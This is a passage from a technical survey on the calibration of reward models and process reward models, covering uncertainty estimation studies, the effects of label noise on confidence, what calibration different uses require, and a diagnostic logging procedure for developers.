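*RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating an uncertainty range for each reward: averaging 20 small output networks, averaging 8 lightly fine-tuned copies of the model, switching off random units in a DPO-trained policy, and applying Bayesian inference to the final layer. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench.

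ECE was mostly below 0.10, and no method was consistently best. The base model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the base model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

The low ECE is partly due to the study's design. When choosing training settings, the researchers first ruled out any with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so badly calibrated settings had little chance of reaching the final comparison. The smaller models' predictions also clustered around 0.5, which keeps ECE low even when a model has learned little. These models' confident predictions were slightly overconfident.

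The study also measured how often observed frequencies fell outside the predicted ranges. This error was typically below 0.04, although one method's error rose sharply with a 32-billion-parameter model. Very wide ranges would score perfectly on this measure, so the study's main ranking gives credit for right picks and deducts for wrong ones when the two responses' ranges do not overlap. The study did not test whether better ranges lead to better policies.

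Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, asked how calibration relates to accuracy. They took Bradley–Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. From the four scores they computed the probability that each response is the best one,

$$P(i\text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^4 e^{r_j}},$$

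and compared it with how often that response was correct. (The paper's appendix prints the formula with plain scores instead of exponentials. This is presumably a slip, since negative scores would otherwise give negative probabilities.)

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in safety and relevance, whereas a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer without changing the model's confidence much.

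Part of the correlation may be automatic. If two models each have an average confidence of 95%, and one is right 75% of the time and the other 85%, the more accurate one will have the lower ECE even though its confidence is no more informative. The labels also record which answer is correct, not how many people prefer it, so the study cannot show whether the models represent disagreement well.

Thies and colleagues also prove that calibrated pairwise probabilities do not guarantee calibrated probabilities for longer rankings. In one of their examples, all six orders of three responses are equally likely, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 to one order, 1/3 to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is correctly 1/2, but the model gives two of the responses a 5/12 chance of being best instead of the correct 1/3. A developer who needs the chance that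 a response is the best of several should measure the calibration of that probability directly.

### Calibration of process reward models

Park and colleagues define a process reward model's target as the chance that a particular solver reaches the right answer from the current step. They estimated this chance by sampling continuations and compared it with the scores of published models, mainly the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model.

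Across six solvers, the reward model's ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, whose problems are similar to those used for calibration, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME competition problems. Most of the error came from overestimating the solver's chance of success. This is partly because the Qwen team's hard labels are nearly always 1, even for steps from which the solver succeeds only 30% of the time. The model's input also does not identify which solver will continue the solution, so its scores cannot be calibrated for every solver.

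Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning helped when nearly all scores were too high, as with the weakest solver, but they usually failed on AIME. Fine-tuning the output layer on sampled success rates with a quantile loss worked better, because the correction could depend on the problem and the step. This fine-tuning reduced expected calibration error to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to at most 0.10 on AIME.

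The lowest of these values was for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where the ECE fell to 0.004. That solver gets only 0.4% of the problems right in a single attempt, so a model that always predicted failure would also have a very low ECE, even though it couldn't tell which problems the solver would get right. On MATH500, a variant of ECE that gives every bin the same weight got worse for two of the six solvers.

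### An experiment with wrong labels

None of these studies varied the share of wrong training labels. Khan and Misri (2026) did so in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* with Laya, a model that reads a message and a question with several named answers and gives each answer a probability. Laya is a classifier, not a reward model, but its training loss is also based on cross-entropy. They replaced a share of the labels in 2,818 training examples and tested on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged.

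| Wrong training labels | Accuracy (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, random | 86.7 | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, random | 83.5 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, random | 78.1 | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, most easily confused answer | 79.4 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy and ECE hardly changed, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident, which only the signed difference between confidence and accuracy shows. With 40% wrong, average confidence was about 54%, near what one would expect from a model that has learned how often the recorded label is right.

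The last row shows that calibration measures can understate the harm from systematic label errors. Replacing labels with the answer most easily confused with the right one reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random replacement at the same rate, but it changed both calibration measures less.

Each noisy setting had one run, compared with four for clean labels. The training procedure also fitted its temperatures on examples with the same share of wrong labels. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the underconfidence comes from the training targets, the temperatures or both.

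Khan and Misri also found that raising the number of passes from 4 to 54 on a clean set of 143 examples tripled ECE, from 6.7% to 20.6%, but changed accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.9 points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage from repetition. They also had an independent language model relabel the test set. Its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of the examples, and Laya's answers were wrong on 40% of those but only 12% of the others. The disputed examples may simply be harder, but they are the ones to check first when some of a model's apparent errors could be labeling errors.

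### Uses that need calibrated gaps

A reward model can be badly calibrated and still do its job. The table lists what different uses require.

| Use | What the scores have to get right |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a fixed N, beam search | Order of responses to the same prompt |
| Policy training with a KL penalty | Relative sizes of the gaps |
| Soft pseudo-labels and confidence filters | Probability of preference |
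| Choosing how many solutions to sample, declining to answer, monitoring | Probability of success for the solver in use |
| Choosing which pairs to label next | Uncertainty about the reward itself |

Policy training falls in between because changing the KL penalty can offset a uniform error in the reward gaps, but not the uneven shrinkage that label flips cause. Symmetric losses are minimized by infinite gaps, so they are suitable only for the first row.

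Sampling budgets show what overconfidence costs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, reaching at least one success with probability $C$ takes about

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For $C = 0.99$, that is 7 attempts at $p = 0.5$ and 44 at $p = 0.1$. A reward model that predicts 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 would stop after 7 attempts, which succeed only 52% of the time.

Park and colleagues saw this with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, where choosing the best of 64 solutions gave 64.4% accuracy. Budgets based on the original scores allowed about one solution per problem, and accuracy fell to 46.7%, no better than a single attempt. With calibrated scores, the method used 36% of the full budget and reached 62.2%. On AIME, it used over 90% of the budget for every solver, so calibration saved little.

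Choosing which pairs to label takes more than a calibrated probability, because a prediction of 0.5 may mean either that the responses are equally good or that the model does not know. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a distribution over possible reward models and choose the pair whose label is expected to give the most information about which model is right. With two equally likely models, a label gives about half a bit of information on average if one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, but none if both predict 0.5. Their abstract reports better calibration and more efficient use of labels than other Bayesian methods, in simulated control tasks rather than with language models.

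### A diagnostic procedure

The procedure below follows from the arithmetic and experiments above, and no study has tested it as a whole.

1. Keep about 500 clean comparisons out of training. Collect several careful votes on each pair and store them individually. Include at least 100 pairs in which the better response is the shorter or plainer one.
2. Use half of the clean set to estimate the flip rate and fit any temperature, and the other half for measurement. Reserve a separate test set for the final model.
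3. After each epoch or label refresh, log the training loss, and log accuracy and log loss on both the clean pairs and the ordinary held-out pairs.
4. On the clean pairs, also log confidence minus accuracy, overall and in three to five bins. Log the spread of the reward gaps on the same pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the shorter-or-plainer pairs alone. In each new round, add about 100 clean comparisons of the current policy's responses and report them separately.

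With 250 pairs for measurement and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error of confidence minus accuracy is a little under 3 points. A reading of −12 points is therefore clear evidence of a problem, but −3 could easily be noise. Developers who need to detect smaller differences should enlarge the clean set before adding more bins.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
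| Confidence is below accuracy on clean pairs but matches it on ordinary held-out pairs | Random flips have shrunk the gaps | Correct the training loss for flips |
| Training loss falls and gaps grow, while held-out log loss rises and accuracy is flat | The model is memorising labels | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Accuracy rises on ordinary held-out pairs but falls on the shorter-or-plainer pairs | The model is learning a bias in the labels | Collect trusted labels or reweight the data |
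| Confidence exceeds accuracy after a switch to a corrected loss | The assumed flip rate is too high | Lower it and retrain |
| Some bins are too confident and others too cautious | Errors depend on the content | Estimate flip rates for separate groups of pairs |
| Confidence rises after a refresh while clean accuracy stays flat | The model is confirming its own labels | Go back to the original labels |
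| Only the current policy's responses show overconfidence | The policy has moved beyond the training data | Label new comparisons |

Random flips lower a model's confidence on clean pairs, while memorisation raises it, so a model with both problems may show almost no gap between confidence and accuracy at one checkpoint. Tracking the gap over training usually separates the two effects. Confidence minus accuracy starts out negative, then rises past zero as the network begins to fit individual labels, and the held-out log loss starts to rise at about the same time. The developer can see this only by logging from the first epoch, and several times within it if training lasts for a single pass.
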